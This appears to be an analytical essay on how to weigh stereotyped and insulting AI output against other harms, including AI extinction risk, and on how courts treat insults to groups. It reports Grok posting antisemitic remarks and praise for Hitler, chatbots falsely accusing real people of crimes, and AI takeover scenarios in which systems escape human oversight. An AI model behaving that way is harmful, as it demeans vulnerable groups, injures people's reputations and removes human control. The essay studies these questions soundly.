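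Suppose, with invented figures, that managers ask an assistant for a million pieces of text about staff and training, and that 5 per cent of the texts portray older workers as unable to learn new software. That makes 50,000 stereotyped texts. If managers read 40 per cent of them with any attention, there are 20,000 exposures. If 2 per cent of these exposures noticeably shift a manager's belief, there are 400 shifts. Perhaps one in ten of the managers concerned has to decide whether to hire an older applicant before the shift wears off, which leaves 40 decisions, and the shift tips one in twenty of those. The result is two lost jobs:

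*1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2*

Two jobs lost per million texts is a small effect per text, but at the same rates, a billion texts would mean 2,000 lost jobs. The estimate is also very sensitive to the five proportions behind it. Doubling all five would raise the loss from a million texts to 64 jobs, and halving them would lower it to a sixteenth of a job. Even if each proportion were known to within a factor of two, which would be rather good for this subject, the total could still be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction.

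A model's biased associations may also fail to affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, which asked eight models to divide 100 points among possible social positions for people with various Chilean surnames. Seven clearly gave surnames associated with the elite more high-status points than common ones, by as many as 62 points. The models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. The surname made almost no difference to most models' scores, and stronger associations did not reliably go with larger differences. Eight models are too few to rule out a relation, and human managers may well behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to infer biased decisions from biased associations.

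The chain also leaves out other routes to harm. The text can distress members of the group who read it, even if no manager is involved. In the experiment with attractive faces, the pictures affected decisions without any obvious change in what participants believed about a group. The estimate of two lost jobs therefore covers only one route.

### An insult that nobody in the group sees

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a contemptuous joke about Roma, laughs at it and deletes it. No Roma person ever hears the joke, so it causes them no experiential harm. It could still cause serious pragmatic harm. If it makes the landlord a little more willing to refuse the next Roma family that applies, that family may lose a home and never learn why.

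More often the joke will make no detectable difference. Defenders of restrictions on hate speech often compare such speech to pollution, since one car's exhaust may harm nobody while the exhaust of a million cars makes people ill. Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point about discrimination. Each act may do almost no harm by itself, but the harm can rise steeply once a person has suffered enough of them, so he thinks we should judge sets of acts as well as single ones. He adds that stigma spreads within a group in a way that pain doesn't. Treating one Black person as tainted is likely to affect how people see other Black people, whereas insulting someone with green eyes doesn't affect others with green eyes.

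This is a good reply because it lets someone who cares only about effects object to a model that tells such jokes to thousands of landlords, even if no single joke matters. But Simpson would point out that the comparison assumes the jokes have a significant combined effect. We know that exhaust contributes to bad air, while the jokes might contribute very little to prejudice that landlords already have.

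If the jokes have no effect, people who hold this view must say that the jokes do no harm. Many people will feel that something is still wrong. *No Disrespect*, a paper on why discrimination is bad, offers an explanation, arguing that intuitions about disrespect may be reactions to what an act reveals about a person's character and not to anything bad about the act. That seems plausible for the landlord, who asked for the joke. It is less clear what to say if the model gives the joke to someone who neither asked for it nor wanted it, since the joke may not reveal anyone's contempt. One could blame a careless developer, or conclude, harshly but not absurdly, that without contempt or effects there is little left to object to.

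### Distress that rests on prejudice

Distress is harder to weigh if it comes from the kind of attitude that makes stereotypes harmful. In one of the studies by Wang and colleagues, men tended to find it more harmful when software wrongly detected an item such as lipstick on a man than on a woman. They suggest that this may come from anxiety about masculinity or from hostility to transgender people. If so, they say, designers should "down weight" the distress.

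If we simply added up people's feelings, enough prejudiced viewers would make almost any picture of an unpopular minority count as harmful. Suppose 900 people each feel one point of annoyance at a picture of a man in lipstick, and 100 people each feel five points of pleasure at finding someone like themselves in it. The picture does 900 points of harm and 500 points of good, so by this measure the developer should remove it.

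One answer is to count later effects as well as everyone's immediate distress. Removing such pictures might teach viewers that men in lipstick are shameful, which over the years could cause far more misery than the annoyance it prevented. This keeps the theory intact but makes the right answer depend on a forecast. Lippert-Rasmussen's weights help somewhat, since the 100 may be worse off than the 900 and would then count for more. His allowance for desert might also reduce the weight of a bigot's annoyance, although it is hard to say that a man deserves to be upset if his father taught him to fear looking feminine.

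The other answer is to exclude distress that rests on prejudice, which is close to what Fraser does with the white supremacist who can't bear to live among equals. But measuring distress doesn't show which distress to exclude. Somebody has to judge that one person's reaction expresses a fair demand and another's a wish to keep people in their place, and that judgment seems to need an idea of equal standing. Wang and colleagues also offer their two explanations as possibilities and did not test them, so a designer who discounted men's answers on that basis would be guessing. This case is a stronger objection to the view than the unseen joke, because it suggests that effects can't be weighed without some of the ideas the view was supposed to replace.

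### What would show the harm to be large or small

The most convincing evidence of a large harm would come from experiments that randomly assigned people to see stereotyped or unstereotyped output and then tracked their behavior. If managers still rejected more applicants from the stereotyped group months later, or members of the group applied for fewer jobs, that would be much stronger evidence than a shift on a questionnaire after five minutes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the effects on belief are too slow and diffuse for a short experiment to detect, and they recommend long-term observational studies.

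Such studies should report different effects separately, as *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) does when it pools research on attitudes, trust, wellbeing and behaviour. Children may be a good group to study. Simpson (2019) argues in *‘Won’t Somebody Please Think of the Children?’* that a claim about hate speech's influence on children's attitudes would be easier to test than a general claim that hate speech sustains hierarchy. Researchers could test the effect of the bedtime stories with hardly any female characters in the same way, by asking children some months later who can be the hero.

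Failing to find a harm doesn't show that it is small, since a study with few participants will often find nothing. Abdullah X therefore set a threshold in advance, counting any difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) as too small to matter. Five of the eight models were precise enough to fall within that limit. The other three were not, although none showed a large effect.

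But somebody has to choose the limit, and a tenth of a standard deviation isn't always trivial. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above the average, and prejudice lowers one group's scores by that amount. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 46 per cent of the group will get interviews instead of 50 per cent. An employer with ten applicants from the group wouldn't notice the difference, but a million such applicants would lose about 40,000 interviews.

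## The dispute over whether catastrophic risks should come first

Losing 40,000 interviews would be serious, but some people would still want governments and companies to deal with the risk of human extinction first. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

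The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but not with discrimination or stereotypes. Someone could sign it and still work full-time on reducing bias in hiring software, so showing that catastrophic risks should come first takes further arguments.

### Why some people put catastrophe first

The simplest argument for putting catastrophic risks first is the number of people who could die. About eight billion people are alive, and extinction would kill them all. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) is about eight million.

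Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a country that holds a minority in contempt can change, though too late for many of the people it wronged. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord therefore treat existential catastrophes as a separate category. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this category covers extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

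"Potential" here includes the lives of future generations. People who think those generations' interests should weigh heavily in present decisions are often called longtermists. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of a hundred times as many people as are now alive, and that each counts as much as a living person. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction then means an expected loss of about 800 million lives, compared with eight million if only living people are counted.

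The arguments about irreversibility and the loss of future people apply to only some catastrophes. An engineered virus that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophic harm, but the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

Bostrom's case for expecting such a disaster from AI relies on two claims. The first is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The second is that a system can more easily reach almost any goal if it stays switched on and gains resources. In his best-known example, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, aims to make paperclips. It kills everyone because people might turn it off and their bodies contain useful material.

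The AI researcher David Krueger gave a less exotic version in spring 2026, at US senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat from AI. He said companies are deliberately building agents that can act for long periods without human oversight. If they succeed in building systems that can do everything people do, he expects people to lose their relevance, their power over the future and eventually the resources they need to live. Other species similarly lose their habitats to human projects without anyone hating them. He thought superintelligence might take two years or five, and said he would be surprised if it took 20. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to call extinction a long-term risk.

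Sanders also argued that the threat was being neglected. Governments had neither paused AI development nor agreed a treaty, he said, and the Senate had held "no serious discussions" about it. Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast mocking claims about AI, and objected that the Senate had devoted one of its nine AI forums entirely to this subject. One forum is much less than a treaty, so Sanders has a point about the lack of action, if not the lack of discussion. Neglect can also be a reason to work on representational harm, since the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed often had no time to measure it.

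### Why others put present harms first

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna begin with people already harmed by automated systems. In January 2020, they write, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software had matched his driving licence photograph to a video of somebody else's theft. In 2023 Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent eleven hours in custody after a similar match, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Both are Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched in this way.

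These harms are certain, and they fall largely on people who were already disadvantaged. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about language models made the same argument when an open letter called for a pause in AI development. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they described the harms as "real and present" and attributed them to what people and corporations do.

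In an interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes a further argument about fairness. She says that if we wait for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world, we imply that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Extinction would kill poor people too, as someone who puts catastrophe first could reply, but that doesn't answer her complaint about the order of work. If society deals with extinction first, the delay would harm Williams and Woodruff but not the head of an AI company.

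The argument for putting present harms first because they are certain is much weaker when the harm is a stereotype. Nobody doubts that police arrested Williams or that models produce stereotyped text, but it is far less certain that the text makes anyone's life worse, or by how much. Part of representational harm is therefore speculative too, at least for people who judge portrayals by their effects.

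Writers who put present harms first seldom separate representational harm from the others. Bender and Hanna's book also opens with apps that make fake nude pictures of teenagers and software that picks bombing targets. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does cite two classic cases of representational harm, Sweeney's background-check advertisements and Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned links to pornography. She uses them to show how automated systems put racist ideologies into practice, but doesn't say how the harm compares with a wrongful arrest. Nor could a developer tell from what she and Hanna write about Detroit how much effort to spend on stereotypes.

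### The charge of distraction

Many critics add that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Bender made this charge to the BBC in May 2026, as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In her view, companies that warn about the end of humanity are in effect telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental damage and the exploited workers. The charge is both that the warnings draw attention and money away from other harms and that companies issue them for this purpose.

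Critics have suggested several motives for the warnings about catastrophic risk. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, quoted in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023), called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Bender and Hanna think the warnings make companies look powerful, "if not godlike". In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that supporters of this ambition use the language of safety to evade accountability.

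Such motives are a good reason not to take a chief executive's word for the size of the risk, but they don't show that the risk is small. They are also a poor fit for some of the people involved, such as Sanders, who wants a pause in AI development, which would hardly suit the companies.

Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher and guest on the podcast, made a criticism that seems better. She said that people who discuss nuclear weapons never imagine that the bombs make the decisions, whereas talk of AI taking over can draw attention away from the people who build, sell and profit from it. But someone can agree with her about responsibility and still worry about extinction, because a company that releases a system it can't control is to blame for what follows.

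### Managing both kinds of risk

Sætra and Danaher think people who argue about which risk matters could learn from ordinary risk management, where organisations deal with very different risks at the same time. A chemical company, for instance, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may no longer be viable, and sensible executives would do both.

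The usual tool for comparing risks is a matrix of their likelihood and impact. In a tentative version, Sætra and Danaher rate runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction. They then apply the principles that effort should be proportionate to risk and that responses to different risks should fit together. An organisation that recognises a risk can reduce it, pass it to somebody else, stop the activity that causes it or tolerate it, so a government could acknowledge that AI might cause extinction and still decide to do nothing about it for now.

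This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle the hardest comparison. The matrix puts likely, smaller harms in one corner and unlikely, enormous ones in another, and the two sides disagree about how to compare them. It also has a single entry for bias and discrimination, so it puts a refused loan and a stereotyped picture in the same place. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would agree to draw up a matrix, because some critics regard the neutral ranking of risks as a political act.

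In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) likewise take current and long-term risks seriously. But they want the debate to concentrate on accountability, with less attention to superintelligence and the far future.

### Whether social harms can accumulate into a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh has a different reason for rejecting the choice between catastrophic risks and other harms. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause one gradually, as many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way.

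Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of propaganda have left them too suspicious of one another to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

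One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never recover, which an existential catastrophe requires by definition. The scenario also establishes only that such a chain of events is conceivable. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden takeover, but accepts that the idea still needs support from computer simulations.

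Discrimination and hate speech appear in Kasirzadeh's list of social risks, but neither is a main cause of the collapse in the story, and Kasirzadeh adds that not every social risk could contribute to an existential one. If representational harm has a place in the story, it is probably in the propaganda, which works partly by amplifying existing prejudices. A model that kept portraying an ethnic minority as criminals might make people readier to blame that minority for the blackout. This seems plausible for contemptuous portrayals, especially if somebody spreads them on purpose, though existing prejudices might have done the same damage without a model. Stories that call a pig "it", or pictures that make every Indian wedding North Indian, seem much less likely to bring a collapse closer.

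Even a tiny contribution to the risk of collapse could matter a great deal. If contemptuous portrayals raised the chance of a collapse that killed everyone from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent, they would add 80,000 expected deaths, and no study could detect the change. Under the accumulation argument, representational harm could therefore be enormous or negligible, depending on how much it raises that risk, which nobody knows how to estimate. People who think demeaning portrayals injure equal standing would object to measuring the harm this way anyway, because they think the injury is just as bad if society never collapses.

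### Where the two sides disagree

The most obvious disagreement is about probability. At the Senate forum on extinction risk, participants' estimates of the chance of doom ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton has put the odds of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, told the magazine only that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Bender thinks superintelligence will never exist, and she and Hanna dismiss all such figures as fantasy.

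They are right that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from past cases, since there are none. But that doesn't justify choosing zero any more than it justifies choosing 20 per cent. Some of their scepticism about the technology also now looks mistaken. On the podcast, Krueger said that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called this "bullshit", yet AI now writes most of it. This makes it harder to be sure that very capable systems will never be built, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

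The two sides also disagree about the value of future people. Bender objects to ideologies that treat present suffering as immaterial beside a far future full of simulated people, and on the podcast she ridiculed an estimate that there could be 10<sup>58</sup> of them. This disagreement matters more when the probability of extinction is low. If it is one in a thousand, the expected deaths among people now alive number eight million, which is reason enough to worry without counting future people, and the 2023 statement doesn't mention future generations. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected deaths among the living fall to eight. Only someone who counts future people would then put extinction first, because with 10<sup>58</sup> of them the expected loss would be 10<sup>49</sup> lives.

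Whether harms add up is two questions, one causal and one moral. Kasirzadeh asks the causal one, whether many disruptions together could bring about a disaster that none of them would cause alone. The moral one is whether a very large number of insults could be as bad as a small chance of mass death, even if the insults never led to anything worse. Someone could answer yes to one and no to the other. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a set of events that is merely "bad in sum", so a billion separate insults would not qualify, however bad their total.

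Finally, the sides disagree about whether the two kinds of work compete. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist whom Sætra and Danaher cite among the critics, holds that research funding and attention are limited. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns on extinction risk, argued that the two fields had separate, growing funding and attracted different people. It made this argument before chatbots made AI a subject for legislatures, so the argument is weak evidence about the present.

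How much the two concerns compete probably depends on the resource. They need not compete much over legislation, because both sides could support compulsory audits of algorithms or limits on military AI. Only experiments can settle whether warnings about extinction crowd out public concern about bias or make people more worried about AI in general. Competition is most likely inside companies, where an evaluator who spends a week checking whether a model would help someone make a pathogen can't spend that week checking how it portrays Roma.

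## Whether the law offers a scale of severity for insults to groups

An evaluator who has to choose between those two weeks of work might look for an existing ranking of insults to groups by severity. Courts seem a likely source, because judges have decided for decades which attacks on a group are bad enough to forbid, and juries in ordinary libel cases award money for damaged reputations.

### How the United States gave up on group libel

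Group libel law in the United States reached its high point in 1952, when the Supreme Court upheld Joseph Beauharnais's conviction by five votes to four in *Beauharnais v. Illinois*. Beauharnais, who ran a segregationist organisation called the White Circle League, had distributed leaflets in Chicago accusing Black people of rapes and robberies and urging the city to keep them out of white neighbourhoods. A court fined him $200 under an Illinois statute that made it a crime to portray "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in a class of citizens of any race or religion and so expose them to contempt.

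Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state that may punish a libel on one person may also punish the same libel on a defined group. He added that a man's job, his schooling and the dignity other people accord him may depend as much on his group's reputation as on his own merits. Frankfurter had both allocative and dignitary harm in mind, but he didn't say how much of either the leaflet had done. The trial judge had told the jury to convict if they found that Beauharnais had published it, so the verdict didn't depend on the amount of harm.

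Later decisions took away most of the ruling's support. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits libel law, and that a public official who sues must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. When Skokie tried to keep the Nazi marchers out, a federal appeals court said it doubted that *Beauharnais* was still good law. *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) struck down a city's ban on burning crosses and similar displays because it singled out messages about race, religion and a few other subjects. *Matal v. Tam* (2017) extended protection even to trademarks that disparage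 a group.

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but few lawyers would expect a similar conviction to survive today. Even a very severe insult to a group is usually lawful in the United States unless it is also a threat or an incitement, so American judges seldom have to decide how severe such an insult is.

### Who may sue, and for what

A member of the group who sues for defamation faces an older obstacle, because she must show that readers would take the statement to be about her in particular. When the group is large, they rarely would. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait*, another case from 1952, a gossipy book had made insulting claims about the sexual lives of a Dallas department store's staff. A federal judge let 15 of the store's 25 salesmen sue, but dismissed the claim of 30 saleswomen because the store employed 382.

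This rule is reasonable if the only injury is to individual reputations, since a reader learns little about any one person from a slur on 382 people. But if an insult slightly lowered the reputation of each of 40 million people, none of them could sue, however large the total harm.

Libel law once let juries compensate injuries that nobody can measure, by presuming that a libel had damaged the plaintiff and awarding whatever seemed right, without evidence of any harm. The Supreme Court restricted this in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a case about a Chicago lawyer whom a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society had called a "Leninist". After the ruling, private plaintiffs who proved only carelessness had to show actual injury. The Court defined actual injury broadly, to include humiliation, mental anguish and lower standing in the community, and said that the evidence need not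 put a dollar value on it.

In 1985 the Supreme Court again allowed juries to presume damages where the speech was not about a matter of public concern. It upheld an award of $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages over a false credit report sent to only five subscribers. So American law does assign dollar amounts to reputational harm, at least when a statement identifies a particular person or firm. But juries set these amounts, and another jury might well have chosen a very different one.

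In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), Black parents sued the tax authorities for failing to withdraw tax exemptions from private schools that discriminated by race, arguing that this failure stigmatized them. The Supreme Court accepted that stigma is one of the most serious consequences of discrimination by a government, but held that only people who were themselves denied equal treatment by the government can sue over it. Otherwise, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, a Black person in Hawaii could challenge the tax exemption of a school in Maine. In effect, an American federal court will hear a complaint about stigma only if something close to an allocative harm comes with it. But the rule concerns who may sue, so it does not show that the person in Hawaii is unharmed.

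### The European threshold

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states, so a person insulted by a politician must argue that her own country's courts should have given her redress. She will usually rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and Article 14, which forbids discrimination. It is difficult to explain how an insult to a whole people affects the private life of someone the speaker never named.

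In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a refugee's complaint about an anti-immigrant letter in a Greek newspaper, because the letter concerned immigrants in general. Its approach changed with *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), which Herring and Robinson's *A right to live without stigma?* treats as the start of a new line of cases. A man of Roma origin objected to an academic book with passages about Roma as thieves and drug dealers, and to two dictionaries that gave "miserly" as a meaning of the Turkish word for Gypsy. He lost because the court held that Turkish judges had been entitled to read the book differently and that the dictionaries recorded how people used the word. But it accepted that negative stereotyping of a group, "when it reaches a certain level", can affect its members' sense of identity and self-worth, and therefore their private lives.

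The European Court of Human Rights did not explain what that level was until 2021, when it decided two cases about Volen Siderov, the leader of a Bulgarian nationalist party. *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria* (2021) concerned a long run of television programmes and speeches about "Gypsy terror", and the other case concerned antisemitic books and speeches. Both judgments list the same relevant factors. On 12 May 2026, in *Budinova and Isaev v. Bulgaria* (2026), the court applied these factors to two speeches that another party leader, Valeri Simeonov, had made in the Bulgarian parliament.

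The list begins with the characteristics of the group, such as its size, homogeneity, vulnerability and position in society. Roma plainly counted as vulnerable. The court has not said whether an insult to a larger group is more serious because it injures more people, or less serious because it is less personal.

The next factor is the content of the statements. Simeonov had described part of the Roma population as "brazen, arrogant and brutalised humanoids" and said that theft had become their way of life. He had repeatedly said that he meant only some Roma, but the judges gave this little weight because the public was unlikely to have analysed his wording and would have been left with a hostile impression of Roma in general.

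The remaining factors are the form and context of the statements, their reach, the position of their author and how far they affected a core aspect of the group's identity and dignity. Simeonov spoke from the rostrum of parliament on behalf of his parliamentary group, and he later became deputy prime minister. The judges thought such a person's words carry more weight than a private individual's. They did not think it mattered much that there were only two speeches and no sustained campaign.

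No factor takes precedence, and none has a fixed weight. In all three Bulgarian cases the judges found that the factors supported the same conclusion, so they did not have to weigh one against another. They came closest to doing so in *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria*, the antisemitism case of 2021. Siderov had put his worst claims, including Holocaust denial, in two books that few people seem to have read. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the books' impact must at first have been rather limited, but thought that they became more notorious after he came second in a presidential election. It is unclear whether the books would have been enough if he had stayed obscure.

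The 2026 judgment also bears on the dispute over whether portrayals matter only through their effects. Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation had dismissed two Roma journalists' claim against Simeonov because they had not shown specific consequences in their own lives, such as an employer or a landlord turning them away. In effect, it required proof of allocative harm. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation and faulted the Bulgarian courts for accepting only "actual and observable consequences" as proof that the speeches had affected the journalists.

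Yet the journalists received no money for the injury. They had asked for 2,500 euros each, but the judges held that the finding of a violation was satisfaction enough and awarded only legal costs, a total of about 4,240 euros.

The judges described an injury to people's sense of identity and feelings of self-worth. These are effects, so the judgment doesn't support Waldron's view that an attack on people's standing is an injury whatever its effects. The judges didn't require proof that the effects had occurred. They asked whether the speeches were capable of having them, and under an earlier ruling the applicants' own perceptions are not decisive. This resembles the old presumption of damage in libel, since judges infer the harm from the words, the speaker and the audience. Nobody measured whether anyone's self-worth fell, so the judgment is not evidence that it did.

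### Hatred and ridicule in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court drew a sharper line in *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013). William Whatcott had distributed flyers attacking gay people in crude terms. Saskatchewan's human rights code prohibited publications that expose people to hatred, ridicule them, belittle them or otherwise affront their dignity on grounds including sexual orientation. The Court upheld the prohibition on hatred and struck out the rest. It defined hatred as detestation and vilification, well beyond dislike or disdain. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the context would think a publication likely to expose the group to hatred in this sense. The Court found that only two of the four flyers met it.

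Like its European counterpart, the Canadian court did not require proof that the publications had caused anyone to discriminate. It held that a legislature may act on a reasonable fear of harm. But it was much more definite about what falls below the threshold. Ridicule, however hurtful, ranks below hatred and stays lawful under such a code.

This is not much help with most of what generative models produce. A story that belittles a group and a set of pictures that leaves the group out would both be lawful, and the judgment gives no way to tell which is worse.

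### The European factors applied to three kinds of output

None of these judgments concerns a generative model. What follows applies the European factors to three kinds of output only as an exercise, not as a prediction of any court's decision.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered users of the social network X with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) reports that xAI apologised for what it called "horrific behavior" and said it had reworked the system. Nearly every European factor points towards severity. The judges in *Behar and Gutman* said it was beyond doubt that Jews in Europe can be seen as a vulnerable minority, and they treated antisemitic narratives and Holocaust denial as extreme stereotyping. The posts were public, on a very large network, and became international news.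 The speaker's position is harder to judge, because a chatbot holds no office, but this one belonged to a company run by one of the best-known people in the world. If a prominent politician had written the same posts, they would very probably have met the threshold. The apology might reduce what xAI owed anyone, but it wouldn't make the posts less severe.

A model that writes school exercises might usually give a Roma name to any child who is failing in a story. The group is again vulnerable, and the stereotype concerns ability, which matters to a schoolchild. But each story is only about one invented pupil. It contains nothing like Simeonov's "humanoids", and even the book in *Aksu*, with its passages about thieves and drug dealers, led to no finding against Turkey.

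The setting might make up for some of this. In another European case, *F.O. v. Croatia*, a teacher had called a pupil a moron and an idiot in front of the class. As Herring and Robinson explain, the judges found that the insults affected the boy's private life, and stressed that he was a minor under the teacher's authority. A textbook or an official exercise has some of the same authority. If a state school had chosen the software, the state might also be responsible for the stories themselves, and not only for failing to protect pupils from a private company. A single story would surely fall short of the threshold, but one could argue that a well-documented pattern in software approved by a ministry meets it.

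The last case is a set of images of engineers in which nearly everyone is a man. Women have a long history of exclusion from the profession, but they are half the population and a very varied group. The main difficulty is that the images contain no negative statement about women, though someone could argue that they send an implicit message. Herring and Robinson discuss an English case, *Crowter*, in which people with Down syndrome argued that abortion law implies that disabled lives are worth less. They lost, although the Court of Appeal seemed to accept that an implicit message could breach Article 8 in the right circumstances. But their complaint concerned an Act of Parliament, which has an authority that a set of images lacks. The images would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

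The exercise puts Grok's posts first, the failing pupils second and the engineers last. Few people would dispute that order, but it depends almost entirely on the content. The images of engineers may have a far larger audience than Grok's posts had, and in none of the Bulgarian cases did the judges have to decide whether a huge audience could make up for mild content. If the images turned out to discourage thousands of girls from studying engineering, someone who judged portrayals by their effects might reverse the order, and the European factors would have given her no reason to expect that.

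### Where the comparison with human speakers strains

In the Bulgarian judgments, the court repeatedly says that the statements were meant to vilify. It is doubtful that Grok meant anything, and Musk said that users had manipulated it. Browning, a retired judge, looks for intent in the company instead. People wrote the algorithms, selected the training data and tuned the system, so he would ask whether they knew that a statement was false or likely to be. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues similarly in Reason (2025) that a company's knowledge may count against it if it keeps publishing a falsehood after its executives learn of it.

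A developer who ignored an audit about the failing Roma pupils would be in a comparable position. But tolerating a pattern is less bad than wanting to stir up hatred, and has no obvious place on a scale designed for politicians like Simeonov. Some courts don't require intent at all. In 2009 Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled against a mayor who had compared a Roma neighbourhood unfavourably with cows and a rubbish dump, and held that his lack of intent to offend was no defence.

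It is also unclear whose statement a model's output is. A Munich court held that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own statements, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, which none of the cited web pages did. Google has said it will appeal. The court also gave little weight to Google's claim to free expression, because an AI's opinion is the result of an algorithm and not anybody's conviction. By the same reasoning, a model's insult to a group may be milder than a politician's, since the model's insult doesn't show the group that any particular person despises them.

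Many outputs are also seen by only one person. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer included the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), the court found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that, given its warnings about errors, no reasonable reader would take the answer as fact. The journalist never republished the claim, and Walters testified that it had done him no actual damage. Browning rejects the argument about warnings because readers also know that newspapers make mistakes, yet newspapers still lose libel cases.

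Neither side of that argument has much bearing on stereotypes. Nobody takes a story about a failing pupil as fact, so a warning that it may be inaccurate would change nothing. Defamation law also requires that someone other than the target receive the statement, so it would not cover a chatbot that insults a user's ethnic group in a private conversation with her.

Later claimants have tried to avoid Walters's difficulties by pointing to repetition, warnings to the company and financial loss. The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbots kept generating claims that he had committed sexual assault after the company knew they were false. A Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss his case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation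 precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over a summary that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company wants more than $100 million. A survey of such disputes by the Taiwanese news outlet 報新聞, *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found no ruling on the merits by mid-November 2026.

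A sum like Wolf River's is a demand, and a court may award far less or nothing. But the company could at least support it by producing the cancelled contracts. A Roma family whose landlord has read many contemptuous stories about Roma has no similar evidence to offer.

Law that judges individual statements is least suited to a harm that may exist only across many of them. The European court has taken note of repetition, observing in *Budinova and Chaprazov* that Siderov had conveyed his message "bluntly and repeated many times over". But any one of his programmes was hostile by itself, whereas a single picture of a male engineer is not. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Edwards and Binns, 2024) criticises libel law for concentrating on damages rather than the systematic prevention of future libels, and suggests that something closer to environmental regulation may be necessary.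 The paper is about falsehoods concerning real people, but its argument seems stronger for a skew in a model's outputs, which has no single victim to bring a case.

### Whether this amounts to a scale

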